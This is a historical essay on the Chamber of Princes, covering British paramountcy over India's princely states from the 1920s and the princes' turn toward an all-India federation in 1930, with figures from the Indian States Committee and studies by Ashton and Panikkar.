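# The Chamber of Princes and the failure of the Indian federation planned in 1935

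## The princely states and British supremacy around 1920

The Chamber of Princes, which opened in Delhi in 1921, was an assembly through which the British intended the hereditary rulers of India's princely states to speak to the Crown together. In 1930 its leaders offered to bring their states into a federation with the rest of India. Parliament in London provided for such a federation in the Government of India Act 1935, on condition that enough rulers joined, but in 1939 the rulers refused the terms and the federation never came into being. The princes' bargaining power at each stage depended on their arrangements with the British, which had developed over a century and a half and were still unsettled when the Chamber first met.

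### The states and their rulers

A princely state was a territory where a hereditary Indian prince ruled under British supremacy. It lay outside British India, the provinces that the British governed directly, and British Indian law did not apply to its people. The standard count comes from the Indian States Committee (1929), a three-member committee that the British government appointed in December 1927 to examine its relations with the states. The committee counted 562 states and estates with 68.7 million people, covering about two-fifths of India excluding Burma, and sorted them by their place in the Chamber of Princes. The revenues below are in lakhs of rupees. A lakh is 100,000, and a lakh of rupees was then worth £7,500.

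| Class | Number | Area (square miles) | Population | Revenue (lakh of rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States whose rulers sat in the Chamber in their own right | 108 | 514,886 | 59,847,186 | 4,216 |
| States whose rulers elected twelve of their number to represent them | 127 | 76,846 | 8,004,114 | 289 |
| Estates, jagirs (grants of land revenue) and others | 327 | 6,406 | 801,674 | 74 |

The 108 states thus held 86 per cent of the land and 92 per cent of the revenue, and even among them a few were much larger than the rest. Only 28 states had more than half a million people, according to Ashton's doctoral thesis, *British Policy Towards the Indian States, 1905-1959* (1977), which draws on the India Office records. Hyderabad, in the south, had 12.5 million people, a revenue of about £5 million and an area as large as England and Scotland combined. At the other extreme, Ashton found Veja-no-ness,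 an estate in the Kathiawar peninsula of western India, with 184 inhabitants on less than a third of a square mile.

This unevenness owed much to when the British arrived. From 1766 the East India Company, the trading corporation that conquered much of the country, made treaties in which it lent a ruler troops in return for an annual payment. Jeffrey (1978), in *People, Princes and Paramount Power*, points out that the Company generally kept to these treaties even after the rulers who had signed them ceased to matter, whereas in earlier times a stronger neighbour would have removed such rulers. In the south, conquerors such as the sultans of Mysore had already merged the small territories into large ones, but nobody had done this in central and western India. When the British defeated the Marathas there in 1817, the Governor-General, Lord Hastings, recognised whoever held land at that moment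 without a general enquiry into titles, so hundreds of petty holdings survived into the twentieth century. The Indian States Committee could name only one feature common to all the states, which was that they were not part of British India.

All the princely states had lost their international standing. A ruler could not make war or peace or write to a foreign government, and he needed British approval to cede land to another prince or settle a quarrel with him. Until the early twentieth century the British had acted for the states even in their dealings with each other, so the princes who met in Delhi in 1921 had little practice negotiating with one another.

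Rulers kept wide powers within their states. Panikkar (1927) explained in *An Introduction to the Study of the Relations of Indian States* that in the larger states the ruler held the power of life and death over his subjects, who could not appeal from his courts even to the Privy Council, the highest court of the empire. Most states were autocracies. The prince could alter or withdraw a law as he pleased, and judges and ministers held office at his whim. In some states an old nobility limited his power. In Udaipur, for example, 28 nobles held just over half the land. Mysore, Travancore and Baroda had legislative councils that could discuss bills and suggest amendments. By 1929, 30 of the 108 leading states had set up councils of some kind, most of them purely consultative, and 56 had fixed a privy purse, a set sum for the ruler's own spending. The committee admitted that some of these reforms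 existed only on paper.

The British ranked the princes by the number of guns they fired in salute when a ruler arrived on a formal occasion. The highest number for an Indian prince was 21, and by 1921 five rulers had it: those of Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Gwalior and Kashmir. According to *Russia and India in 1903*, a contemporary account of that year's great imperial assembly, or durbar, the salute also determined the size of a ruler's guard of honour and escort, and a prince with 21 guns could bring 500 followers besides his servants. The ranking was ceremonial and did not accurately reflect population or legal rights. Before the Chamber opened, the leading princes asked for a classification by rights, but the Viceroy, Lord Chelmsford, told them that the salute list was the only one available. Panikkar thought a better one would have required a close search of the government's secret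 archives.

### Treaties, usage and precedent

Paramountcy was the supremacy that the British Crown claimed over the states. The princes looked for its limits in their treaty rights, meaning whatever a state could claim under its treaties, engagements and sanads (written grants) with the British. Only forty states had a treaty. More had an engagement or a sanad, and the British had recognised the rest in other ways.

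Even a treaty gave uncertain protection. In 1800 the Company promised the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, that it had no concern with his children, relations, subjects or servants, over whom he had absolute authority. By 1804 it had secured the appointment of its own choice of chief minister, and in 1820 it appointed British officers to supervise the districts because the state's administration was collapsing. The Indian States Committee cited the case to show that intervention was as old as the treaties and often necessary, though a prince could have cited it as evidence that even a clear promise had done little to restrain the British.

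The British justification rested on usage, meaning what had happened between the two sides over time. In 1877 the Government of India held that where one side had long followed a uniform practice and the other had acquiesced, the practice showed the true relation between them, whatever the documents contained. Usage could help a state that had no documents, but a ruler who let an intrusion pass weakened his ground for resisting the next one.

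A ruler who protested did not necessarily fare better. In the 1870s the Gaekwar, the ruler of Baroda, objected that nothing in his relations with the British entitled them to send a commission into his state. The Viceroy replied that British troops upheld the Gaekwar's government, so the British were partly responsible for his misrule, and in 1875 they deposed him. In 1891, after officials in Manipur had killed a British commissioner and four of his officers, the Government of India declared that international law had no bearing on its relations with the states. The Viceroy Lord Reading stated the British position most plainly in 1926, when he told the Nizam that the Crown's supremacy existed independently of the treaties and that no ruler could claim to negotiate with the British government as an equal.

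The British extended these claims from one state to the next by precedent. Sir William Lee-Warner, a former political officer who wrote the standard work on the subject, explained in a passage that Ashton quotes that when the government wanted to establish a new principle, it waited until the attitude of one state forced it to put the matter in writing. It then declared the principle in an agreement with that state, rather than revising the whole body of treaties. Officials afterwards often took the principle to apply to every state. They used this method most in the second half of the nineteenth century, when they wanted railways and canals to cross state territory and a common policy on customs, currency, salt and opium. Panikkar dismissed Lee-Warner's book as hardly more than a justification of official claims, but that makes it better evidence on this point, because Lee-Warner was describing,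 with approval, how his own service worked.

The return of Mysore to its royal family shows both the same method and a check on it. British officials had run the state since 1831. In 1879 the Government of India proposed to hand it back on terms that obliged the new Maharaja to follow the Governor-General's advice on finance, taxation, justice and trade. It hoped to use these terms as a model for every state that emerged from British management. The Secretary of State in London, Viscount Cranbrook, refused to make them a general rule because the princes might see it as a revision of their treaties. But he let the terms for Mysore stand and encouraged the Viceroy to organise other states on the same principles as opportunities arose.

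In September 1919 Robert Holland, then the official in charge of relations with the states, told the princes that much of their complaint was justified. He said the government had not always asked for the rulers' consent to new doctrine, partly because the doctrine had grown piecemeal out of cases that concerned individual states, and partly because nobody could have obtained the assent of all the rulers within a reasonable time. He called the process benevolent in intention but to some extent arbitrary. In 1927 Panikkar believed, too hopefully, that the government had abandoned this practice and would now judge each state by its own agreements, or by principles that the Chamber had accepted. In 1929 the Indian States Committee agreed that it was wrong to read all the treaties as if they were one document, but it upheld usage as a source of British authority over every state.

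### From interference to alliance

British policy towards the states changed several times before 1920. In the decades before 1857, the East India Company annexed states for misrule or for lack of a direct heir. Most princes stayed loyal during the revolt of that year, and Lord Canning, the first Viceroy, wrote that states such as Gwalior and Hyderabad had acted as breakwaters in the storm. He ended the annexations and guaranteed the rulers' right to adopt heirs, but kept the right to intervene against serious abuses. His successors used that right freely, and Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905, went furthest. Curzon wanted efficient rulers who stayed at home and followed British advice, and in private he compared most of them to undisciplined schoolboys.

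Nationalism gave the British a new reason to seek the princes' support. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, had been moderate in its early years, but after Curzon partitioned Bengal in 1905 a militant movement grew up there and in western India. His successor, Lord Minto, doubted that concessions would win Congress over and looked for firmer allies. In May 1906 he was already writing of a council of princes as a "possible counterpoise to Congress aims". Harcourt Butler, his Foreign Secretary, who handled relations with the states, reasoned in 1909 that the anti-British movement was now permanent and that the government should attach the princes to its side. Minto also feared losing the princes. He had heard that the Maharaja of Gwalior, a favourite of Curzon's, was saying that they would have united to throw off Curzon's rule had it gone on. Minto believed this, though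 Ashton allows that the Maharaja may have exaggerated.

In a speech at Udaipur in November 1909, Minto announced that the government would rarely interfere in the states' internal affairs. Butler wrote the detailed rules. Political officers were not to come between a prince and his subjects, encourage petitions against him, or inspect his administration unless he wished it. The government would act only against misrule so gross that it violated "the elementary laws of civilization". The princes' support in the First World War strengthened the case for keeping them content.

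Opinions differ on how well non-interference worked. The Indian States Committee counted eighteen active interventions in ten years, only three of which deprived a ruler of his powers, and considered this a creditable record. Its chairman, though, was the same Harcourt Butler, and the committee noted that some princes thought the government had acted too late in certain cases. Ashton concludes that standards of administration fell rapidly under non-interference and that by the late 1930s many states had become easy targets for the nationalists. Another weakness for the princes was that the British could change the policy. In 1916 the Government of India agreed with the princes that a ruler who came of age could cancel measures the British had introduced during his minority. The next year the Secretary of State, Austen Chamberlain, made it withdraw the concession, arguing that constitutional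 doctrine was constantly developing and that the British must control its development.

### The other parties

The quarrel over minorities shows that the princes faced two British authorities that worked differently. The Government of India, under the Viceroy, dealt with them day to day through its Political Department, which supervised the states through resident officers. Around 180 officers served in this department and its counterpart for foreign affairs, 70 per cent of them from the Indian Army and the rest from the civil service. The Viceroy held the political portfolio himself, and no member of his executive council spoke for the states. When a case came before the council, the Political Secretary could explain it but not vote, and the princes complained that British India's interests prevailed there. Many smaller states dealt first with a provincial government.

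The Viceroy was subordinate to the India Office, the London ministry under the Secretary of State for India, who answered to Parliament. Retired political officers sat on its advisory council and sometimes opposed the government in India by defending the old powers of intervention. But in 1904, India Office officials had thought that Curzon's wish to strip the princes of any claim to sovereignty risked another revolt.

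Congress had no formal part in any of this in 1920, but everyone planned with its prospects in mind. In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, who had succeeded Chamberlain, declared that British policy aimed at the gradual realisation of responsible government in India, meaning a government answerable to elected Indians. The promise covered only British India, but it still raised a problem for the princes, because the Government of India exercised paramountcy over them and elected politicians might one day run that government. In May 1917 Chamberlain had warned the Maharaja of Bikaner, one of the princes' most active spokesmen, that the more popular the Government of India became, the more control it would claim over the states.

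By the late 1920s the princes wanted a ruling on how far paramountcy extended and who could hold it. Their counsel, Sir Leslie Scott, argued before the Indian States Committee that their relationship with the Crown was a contract, which gave the Crown definite rights over foreign affairs and security and no others. The committee rejected this as contrary to the historical record. Like others before it, it had tried and failed to find a formula that covered every use of paramountcy, since new circumstances might always call for new powers. It concluded that "Paramountcy must remain paramount." On who could hold paramountcy, the committee gave the princes most of what they asked. It held that their relationship was with the Crown, and that the British should not transfer the states, without their agreement, to a new government in British India responsible to an Indian legislature. The committee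 expressed this opinion strongly, but it did not bind Parliament.

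## How the Chamber of Princes was set up and what it could do

British officials discussed a council of princes for fifteen years before the Chamber opened in 1921, and for most of that time they had decided against one. After Lord Minto raised the idea in 1906, Sir Denzil Ibbetson, one of his principal advisers, warned him that princes who could confer might unite against the government. John Morley, then Secretary of State, wondered what such a council would find to discuss and expected its members to look for government secrets. The rulers of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda objected to sitting with lesser princes or with landowners from British India. Minto tried several versions of the plan and then dropped it.

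### From wartime conferences to a permanent body

Ganga Singh, the Maharaja of Bikaner, revived the question in January 1914. As a young ruler he had lived under a political agent who demanded reports on petitions from his subjects, and Ashton traces much of Ganga Singh's later career to that experience. He proposed that the princes should meet before the legislature of British India decided anything that might affect their states. Lord Hardinge, the Viceroy, thought Ganga Singh's note contained "a good deal of rubbish", but saw no harm in discussing an innocuous subject and suggested the management of states whose rulers were still children. Three rulers and three political officers met to discuss this in February 1916.

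The meeting impressed John Wood, the Political Secretary, who had dismissed the idea of a council of princes two years earlier. In May 1916 he recommended one as a "safety valve" for minor grievances and a way to discourage the princes from communicating behind the backs of political officers. He wanted the council to be purely advisory, with no legal powers, and to serve mainly to give the Viceroy the princes' collective support for his measures in the states. The princes who later led the Chamber, by contrast, wanted it to protect them against the officials.

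Lord Chelmsford, the new Viceroy, and his executive council were not ready to go so far. They doubted that a body confined to the states would have enough business, and they first wanted to settle the aims of British rule in India. Chelmsford instead held a Conference of Ruling Princes and Chiefs in recognition of the princes' war services. It opened in Delhi on 30 October 1916 with about forty states taking part, though not Hyderabad, Mysore or Udaipur. The conference endorsed the concession on minorities, but London made the Government of India withdraw it the following year. The India Office then asked to see the agenda of any future conference so that it could remove objectionable subjects.

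At the second conference, in November 1917, the ruler of Bikaner asked for a "constitutional Chamber" to safeguard the rights of the princes. Montagu had promised responsible government to British India three months earlier, and Bikaner wanted the states to keep pace. Chelmsford invited the princes to draft a scheme. The rulers of Bikaner, Alwar, Patiala and Nawanagar wrote it, and in February 1918 they and six other rulers, none from the south, presented it to Montagu and Chelmsford in Delhi. The princes complained there that the British tended to disregard treaty rights. When pressed, they could not cite an instance offhand, and the government asked them to send a list.

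Montagu and Chelmsford adopted most of the scheme in their joint report on constitutional reform later that year. The table compares the four rulers' proposals with their outcomes.

| Proposal of February 1918 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A guarantee that treaty rights and the princes' position as sovereigns would remain intact | The King renewed the promise in 1919 and 1921, but nobody defined the rights |
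| A Chamber of Ruling Princes to protect those rights | A Chamber from February 1921, with advisory functions only |
| An Advisory Board of four princes to advise the Political Department on all matters concerning the states | A Standing Committee of five members, soon raised to seven |
| Judicial tribunals for disputes between states, or between a state and the Government of India | A procedure for formal committees, which the Indian States Committee in 1929 found unused |
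| A Commission of Enquiry before a prince lost his ruling powers | Montagu and Chelmsford adopted the idea, but the Chamber had no part in such cases |
| A joint committee, half from the Chamber and half from the legislature of British India, on matters of common interest | The joint report recommended joint deliberations, but in January 1926 the princes were still complaining that they had not begun |

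The princes therefore obtained the parts of their scheme that let them meet and give advice. The tribunals would have been more useful to them, because an independent panel that could rule against the Government of India would have limited paramountcy case by case, without anyone having to define it. The government never accepted the principle that such a panel could overrule it. In 1926 the Viceroy, Lord Reading, told the Nizam of Hyderabad that the Paramount Power had the right to decide all disputes between states, or between itself and a state (quoted in Panikkar, *Indian States and the Government of India*, 1932).

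The assurance on treaty rights was also qualified. Montagu and Chelmsford promised to respect the rights the princes held under treaties, sanads and engagements "or by established practice", and the last phrase meant that usage could again count alongside the written agreements.

### Membership and rules

The princes and the government next had to decide who could sit in the Chamber. At a conference in January 1919, Chelmsford proposed to admit all rulers with a salute of eleven guns or more, as well as nine-gun rulers who had more or less full powers inside their states or whom the government thought fit to receive them. He also wanted some representation for lesser states. The conference accepted the principal categories, but many rulers of medium-sized states objected to admitting the lesser states, particularly since Chelmsford had hinted that feudatories of existing princes might be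 eligible. In August 1920 the Political Department proposed that 127 small states elect twelve "Representative Members", and the government adopted this compromise. Four seats went to the Bombay states, three to Bihar and Orissa, two each to the Punjab and the Central Provinces, and one to Central India.

Under the final rule, described in Jang's 1933 newspaper article *Ruling Princes in India*, a ruler qualified for one of the 108 individual seats if he had a permanent dynastic salute of at least eleven guns or if the Viceroy considered his internal powers full enough. The remaining 327 estates and minor holdings had no seat.

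The 127 smaller states shared twelve seats, while 108 other states had a seat each. The princes based their claims on the sovereignty of each state rather than its population, so the smaller states could hardly regard themselves as the equals of those with their own seats. By population, the smaller states did not do badly. Each of their twelve members represented about 667,000 people on average, against about 554,000 for each ruler who sat in his own right.

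Chelmsford announced the plan for a permanent Chamber in November 1919. He described it as a consultative, not executive, body with voluntary attendance and voting, according to a cable in Papers Past's *Chamber of Princes*. On 23 December, George V announced that he had assented to the reform Act for British India and agreed to the Chamber (George V, 1919, in *Formation of the Chamber of Princes*). The Viceroy and several princes spent the next year working on its constitution. The King's uncle, the Duke of Connaught, inaugurated it on 8 February 1921 in the hall of public audience of the Mughal palace in Delhi.

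The King's proclamation of that day, published in The London Gazette as *Royal Proclamation* (1921), briefly set out the Chamber's scope. The Viceroy would take its advice "freely" on matters that concerned the states generally, or that concerned them jointly with British India or the rest of the empire. The Chamber would have no concern with the internal affairs of any one state or ruler, or with any one state's relations with the British government. The states' existing rights and freedom of action would not change.

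These limits suited many princes, who did not want their neighbours discussing them. The limits also barred the Chamber from discussing most cases in which paramountcy hurt someone. Members could debate how the government should run states whose rulers were minors, for instance, but a ruler with a grievance against his own political agent could not bring it before them. Since new principles usually arose from individual cases, the Chamber could discuss one only after the government had applied it.

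The Chamber's votes did not bind anyone, including the Viceroy, and its members did not have to vote. George V also said that a prince who had taken no part in a discussion could, at the Viceroy's discretion, record his views on the question separately. This was a courtesy to the rulers who were expected to stay away, but it also let the Viceroy collect dissenting opinions after the Chamber had reached its own.

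The Viceroy presided over the Chamber. The members elected a Chancellor and a Pro-Chancellor from among themselves every year, and Bikaner was Chancellor from 1921 to 1926, according to Open's *The forgotten third chamber of Parliament*. The office was influential enough that rulers were openly contesting it by 1931. It is less clear how far the Chancellor controlled business, but he could probably do much to shape the agenda if the government did not object to the subject. Live History India's *The Forgotten Chamber of Princes* describes him as the head of the Chamber for practical purposes, who decided the day's agenda, while the Standing Committee considered questions that the Crown's representative referred to it. But Kibe, a retired deputy prime minister of Indore, wrote in *The Rejuvenation of the Princes' Chamber* that the Political Department also kept a hold on the Chamber's office.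 Officials attended the Standing Committee's meetings too. The Hindu printed a communiqué in 1921 on one meeting in Delhi where five rulers sat with Wood, the Law Member of the Viceroy's council and several other officials. Hansard (1934) records a minister's statement that the Viceroy was writing to the Chancellor about a convenient time for a session, and that the Chancellor would consult the Standing Committee.

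### The rulers who stayed away

Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Indore, Jaipur and Udaipur refused to take part in the Chamber. Travancore also stayed away. Hyderabad alone had about a fifth of the people in the 108 leading states, so the Chamber lacked much of the weight it needed to speak for the princes.

The Nizam of Hyderabad gave the clearest reason, in a statement that Ashton quotes. He did not want other rulers or their representatives advising on any question affecting his state, because he held that every prince was sovereign and entitled to deal with the British directly. This position was consistent, because if each state's relationship with the Crown rested on a separate treaty, as all the princes maintained, a majority of other princes had no standing in it. The rules met part of his objection by preventing the Chamber from considering matters that concerned Hyderabad alone, but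 a general resolution on railways or customs would still affect Hyderabad, and the Nizam would have had only one of the 120 votes on it.

Kibe recalled that rank mattered too, because former tributaries of the larger princes claimed equal status in the Chamber, which some of the larger rulers tolerated but the more conservative ones did not. His own state, Indore, was one of those that stayed away, so he was well placed to know about this resentment.

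Ashton counts Baroda among the large states that strongly opposed the very idea of a Chamber, yet the Gaekwar had attended the conference of 1916, and in November 1918 he sent the Maharaja of Kolhapur his own plan for one. Under this plan, the princes would draw up the agenda, appoint the office-bearers and question the Political Department about its dealings with the states, and a federal court would hear their disputes with the British. This Chamber would have been stronger in some respects than the one that opened in 1921. The Gaekwar may have stayed out partly because the actual Chamber was too weak, though he also feared that common rules would have a "levelling and corroding influence" on the better treaties.

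The Nizam, who would not let the other princes speak for him, soon tested what he could gain by dealing directly with the British. They had administered Berar, four districts with three million people, since 1853, and from 1902 they held it on a perpetual lease for 25 lakhs of rupees a year. In October 1923 the Nizam asked for it back and offered its inhabitants responsible government. His chief adviser sent copies of the claim to members of the British cabinet. Reading rejected it in March 1925. The Nizam then asked for a court of arbitration, arguing that the two governments were equals in internal matters, and Reading replied with the letter of March 1926 that denied any such equality. Reading also decided to publish the correspondence, because he had noticed other princes moving towards the same theory and wanted them all to understand their position.

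### How the middling states took control

With the largest states absent, control passed to a small group of rulers from Rajputana, western India and the Punjab. The rulers of Bikaner, Alwar, Patiala and Nawanagar had led the discussions since 1917. They ruled medium-sized states, spoke easily with senior British officials and lived within reach of Delhi. Montagu liked them, and Alwar had been his favourite prince since 1913.

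The Standing Committee at first consisted of the Chancellor and one member each from Bombay, Central India, Rajputana and the Punjab. At the first session the princes dropped the regional seats, raised the number of members from five to seven and agreed to elect them on merit. By November 1921 the committee contained all four princes who had drawn up the 1918 scheme, and the rulers of Cutch, Palanpur and Gwalior. Gwalior was the only very large state represented. Its Maharaja had supported the group for years, but he was a Maratha of humble descent, and Ashton found that the others, most of them Rajputs, treated him as an outcaste. He resigned in 1924 and never returned. The same three regions dominated the committee through every later change of members.

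The group also defended itself against the smaller states. When someone proposed at the first session that the Chamber admit more of them, Bikaner spoke of the danger of "our being flooded and out-voted by the lesser Rulers". Alwar warned that princes who had agreed to attend might leave if their views were not given the weight their position deserved. The 127 small states would indeed have outnumbered the 108 larger ones if each had had a vote. But the Nizam and the Gaekwar had used a similar argument against sitting with Bikaner and Alwar.

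These rulers may not have spoken for the princes generally. In 1920 Robert Holland, by then the Agent to the Governor-General in Rajputana, the senior political officer for that region, asked its rulers whether they wanted to abolish his post. Alwar and Bikaner were campaigning for abolition, but only one other state, Banswara, agreed with them, and most of the rest wanted to keep the Agent. Holland complained that the government listened too much to princes who spoke good English and were used to public life, and too little to others with as much influence at home. Montagu did not believe him, and Holland had an interest in the answer and had let the rulers know his opinion when he asked. Still, the replies suggest that the leaders' neighbours did not support them on an issue that mattered greatly to them.

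### What the Chamber achieved in the 1920s

The list of treaty infringements that the government had asked for in 1918 produced twenty-three points of political practice, the rules the Political Department followed in dealing with the states. A committee met to discuss them in September 1919. Its members were five rulers (the four who had written the scheme and the Maharao of Cutch), Holland, and Sir George Lowndes, the Law Member. They disagreed at once about procedure. Alwar wanted both sides to define their relative positions first and derive the rules from that, which would have required the government to state the limits of paramountcy. Lowndes proposed starting from existing practice and identifying where it conflicted with the treaties. Everyone accepted Cutch's suggestion that they take up the twenty-three points immediately while keeping the right to return to Alwar's method.

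The committee settled four points:

- princes' tours and visits abroad
- the procedure when criminal courts in British India needed evidence taken in a state
- the building and upkeep of telephone lines in the states
- the purchase of houses by princes in British India

None of these addressed when the British could intervene in a state. The government was pleased and reported a "marked growth of mutual confidence". The princes attached their own note to the report, insisting that the treaties were the only test of their rights and that neither time nor accumulated practice could alter them.

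Discussion of the remaining points dragged on after the Chamber opened. In January 1924 the Standing Committee put Alwar's method to J.P. Thompson, Wood's successor as Political Secretary. Thompson answered that many of the treaties were over a century old, and that examining them thoroughly might justify an even stricter practice. By August he was willing to draft some principles with Alwar, provided that they gave due weight to usage and bound neither side, which would have left the princes in roughly the same position as before.

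They did better over the press. During the non-cooperation movement of 1920 to 1922, when nationalists boycotted British institutions, newspapers in Indian languages attacked the princes more and more fiercely. A government committee then recommended repeal of the Press Act of 1910, which had given the rulers some protection. The princes could have sued, but they considered a court appearance beneath them. In November 1921 Alwar moved a resolution in the Chamber for a special law. Gwalior opposed it because he thought asking for protection would advertise the princes' weakness, but no one supported him. In September 1922, six months after the repeal, the government asked the Legislative Assembly, the lower house for British India, for permission to introduce a bill. The Assembly refused, and the next day Reading used his reserve power to make it law.

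This was the Chamber's clearest success, though the government had its own reasons for acting. Lord Peel, the new Secretary of State, had insisted on protection for the princes. The Home Member of the Viceroy's council, who had signed the report in favour of repeal, changed his mind because he feared that neglected princes might encourage sedition against the British. The episode also gave the princes reason to worry about the future, since the elected members had shown how they would decide if they had the power.

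The Chamber sometimes made it harder for its leaders to get a hearing on constitutional questions. In May 1922 Bikaner asked Reading for a round-table conference with selected princes. Thompson objected that such a conference implied a meeting of equals, which was impossible between princes and a Viceroy, and the government told Bikaner to use the Chamber. Two years later Bikaner asked for informal talks and a committee to settle the states' position well before the next reforms in British India. Reading refused again, saying that private talks would create a clique within the Chamber, although according to Ashton a clique already ran it.

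A resolution could still oblige the government to respond. In January 1926 the Maharaja of Bharatpur complained that the states' subjects paid customs duties and salt tax set by a legislature in which the states had no voice, and that the states received no share of the proceeds. The Chamber supported him unanimously, and Reading appointed a committee of his council to examine the claim. Thompson, who sat on it, thought the princes had a good case on customs. His colleagues outvoted him and held that the states could not have a say in customs policy without entering a customs union with British India.

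Some of the princes' other gains in these years owed little to the Chamber. Montagu and Chelmsford had recommended that the states deal directly with the Government of India instead of with provincial governments, where elected ministers would soon share power. Between 1920 and 1924 the government made this change for thirteen Punjab states, five in the south and a large group in western India. Individual princes also took their complaints to London in person, and Montagu encouraged them because he distrusted the political officers. Jang still had a point in calling the Chamber a break with the past. The British had long discouraged the states from consulting one another, and now the rulers met openly, elected their own spokesmen and could agree on a demand before putting it to the Viceroy.

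The princes still lacked the means to follow a demand through. In 1927 Reading's successor, Lord Irwin, held the informal talks that Reading had refused, and the princes then got the enquiry they had wanted since 1924. The enquiry, known as the Indian States Committee, assembled in Delhi in January 1928 and found that the princes had no case ready. After seven years the Standing Committee still had no permanent office or secretariat, and many states had no properly arranged archives from which to document a claim. The enquiry had to tour the states over the winter and hear the princes' case in London in the autumn. It eventually received seventy written replies to its questions, many of them about old boundary disputes, salutes and precedence. Kibe blamed disunity and mismanaged money for the failure of the princes' attempts to run their own office.

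The Standing Committee responded by setting up a Special Organisation to prepare its evidence. Three men directed it: Kailas Haksar, a minister of Gwalior; L.F. Rushbrook Williams, who worked for Patiala; and K.M. Panikkar, who had published his study of the states the year before. The organisation briefed Sir Leslie Scott and four other lawyers. Ashton puts Scott's fees at an estimated £100,000, or about 13 lakhs of rupees. Roughly three-quarters of the Chamber's states associated themselves with this work. Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Travancore, Cochin, Rampur, Junagadh and several others declined to let Scott represent them and sent the enquiry their own written answers.

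## Why the princes proposed federation in 1930

The Indian States Committee's report of March 1929 set no limits on Britain's paramountcy over the states. It advised only against transferring them, without their consent, to an Indian government responsible to an Indian legislature. Motilal Nehru, a Congress leader, and Tej Bahadur Sapru, a Liberal, had already proposed such a transfer in August 1928, in a constitution under which a self-governing India would take over the Government of India's rights over the states. That December, Congress had threatened civil disobedience unless, by the end of 1929, Britain granted India Dominion Status, the self-government within the Empire that Canada and Australia had. The princes therefore faced unlimited British paramountcy and the prospect that elected politicians would soon inherit it.

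Lord Irwin tried to head off civil disobedience by announcing on 31 October 1929 that Dominion Status was implicit in the promise of 1917, and by inviting British India and the states to a conference with the British government in London. Congress leaders would attend only if the conference met to draft a Dominion constitution. Irwin could not promise this, and at the end of December Congress chose civil disobedience and complete independence. With Congress absent, the conference could hardly succeed without the princes. Ashton argues that the Standing Committee saw this and decided not to co-operate in any new constitution until the British settled paramountcy to its satisfaction.

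### From the Chamber to Simla

The princes spent most of the Chamber's February 1930 session, the first held in public, speaking against the committee's report. Patiala, now Chancellor, said that the committee had gone further than the most ardent champion of the Political Department, and that its findings should not bind the states unless the Chamber agreed to them. Bikaner, Alwar, Kashmir and Nawanagar made similar speeches. Their vehemence surprised Irwin. He thought the princes had made a tactical error, because many people in British India regarded paramountcy as the only protection for the subjects of an autocratic ruler.

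Robert Holland, who now sat on the Secretary of State's council in London, thought the princes were acting deliberately. He wrote in March that they were confident the British would accept the advice against transferring them, and so saw no need to please British India. In his view, they could therefore concentrate on dividing sovereignty between themselves and the Crown, so that the British could no longer intervene in a state at their own discretion. In exchange, they could offer to co-operate in a federal scheme. Holland suggested telling them that transfer was just as open a question as paramountcy. Wedgwood Benn, the Labour Secretary of State, agreed and advised Irwin to pass this on.

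Irwin did not do so when he met members of the Standing Committee at Simla, the summer capital, on 14 and 15 July 1930. Representatives of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda also attended. A parliamentary commission under Sir John Simon had recently reported on the government of British India. It expected federation to develop slowly, and for the time being proposed only a Council of Greater India, in which the states and British India could discuss common concerns. The princes at Simla conceded that federation might prove the best solution, but they wanted to accept the council "without hesitation", subject to safeguards. They added that they would need a settlement of paramountcy even if the London conference left the central government unchanged.

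Since the meeting did not ask for immediate federation, Irwin did not think the princes were seeking a bargain that he had to guard against. He indicated that the Viceroy would in time handle the states' affairs alone, without his council, which came close to assuring the princes that control over the states would not pass to an Indian government. He also promised to discuss paramountcy with the Standing Committee after its return from London. An India Office official concluded in a minute that the princes had "on the whole scored". On 1 October Irwin was still predicting that the princes, whatever lip-service they paid to federation, would want to begin with consultation before committing themselves irrevocably, but a month later they agreed to support federation.

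### The schemes of 1930

The initiative for an immediate federation came from Hyderabad, which had always stayed out of the Chamber. In February 1930 Terence Keyes became Resident, the British officer at the Nizam's court. He disliked the Simon Commission's plan for autonomous provinces because they might grow into a powerful federation of their own. That would strengthen regional movements in Maharashtra, Andhra and Berar, and he expected these movements to attack Hyderabad's Muslim oligarchy at the first opportunity. Hyderabad also had no coast. The states of Rajputana and of central and western India could trade through the ports of Kathiawar, but Hyderabad and Mysore depended on the goodwill of the neighbouring provinces. Keyes advised the Nizam to recognise British paramountcy and enter an all-India federation at once, to forestall plots against the state and secure its trade.

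The Nizam had reached some of this by himself. Keyes had found him studying a commercial treaty of 1802 that promised Hyderabad a free port at Masulipatam, on the Madras coast. He accepted the advice on federation, but on paramountcy he would agree to unlimited British power over the princes only if the British did not use it in Hyderabad. On the eve of the Simla meeting Keyes persuaded him to telegraph his delegates that he would join a federation with due safeguards. The telegram arrived too late to influence the talks, and Keyes, whom the government had not allowed to attend, accused the Political Department of sabotage. Ashton rejects the charge that officials were manoeuvring Irwin, who was content with a consultative council. Ashton thinks the Viceroy and the department distrusted both Keyes and the Nizam and dismissed their proposal as the work of two misfits.

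The next scheme came from two of the Chamber's own advisers, Kailas Haksar and K.M. Panikkar of its Special Organisation. They finished the first draft of *Federal India* in August 1930 and published the book on the day the London conference opened. They proposed full responsible government for British India, except that a federal council would take over matters of common concern to British India and the states. According to The Spectator (1930), in what appears to be a review of the book, the council would have 100 elected members of the British Indian legislature and 50 members for the states. The states had rather more than a fifth of India's people and would have a third of the seats. In return for accepting self-government in British India, they would have complete internal autonomy, protected by a supreme court.

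The court made this scheme attractive to the Standing Committee, whose leading members had asked for independent tribunals in 1918. The states would give up control only of matters of common concern, to a council in which they had seats, and judges would protect their remaining powers. The consultative council that the same princes had favoured in July would have left the Political Department's powers as they were, which probably explains much of their change of mind. But a federal constitution would settle only what the states owed to the federation, and the Crown could still claim paramountcy over everything else. The princes would be free of interference only if the British let the court rule on paramountcy as well.

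Sir Mirza Ismail, the chief minister of Mysore, arrived at a similar plan for reasons unrelated to paramountcy. At a conference of southern states in Bangalore in August, he complained that the Simon Commission had wrapped federation in "the misty twilight of a distant future". He called for autonomous provinces, a responsible central government with temporary safeguards, and a closer association between British India and the states. Ashton thinks a conference of the states' subjects, held at the same time, largely inspired the proposal, because Ismail was worried about growing opposition to autocracy. Ismail also hoped that a federation might relieve Mysore of the heavy tribute it paid to the British.

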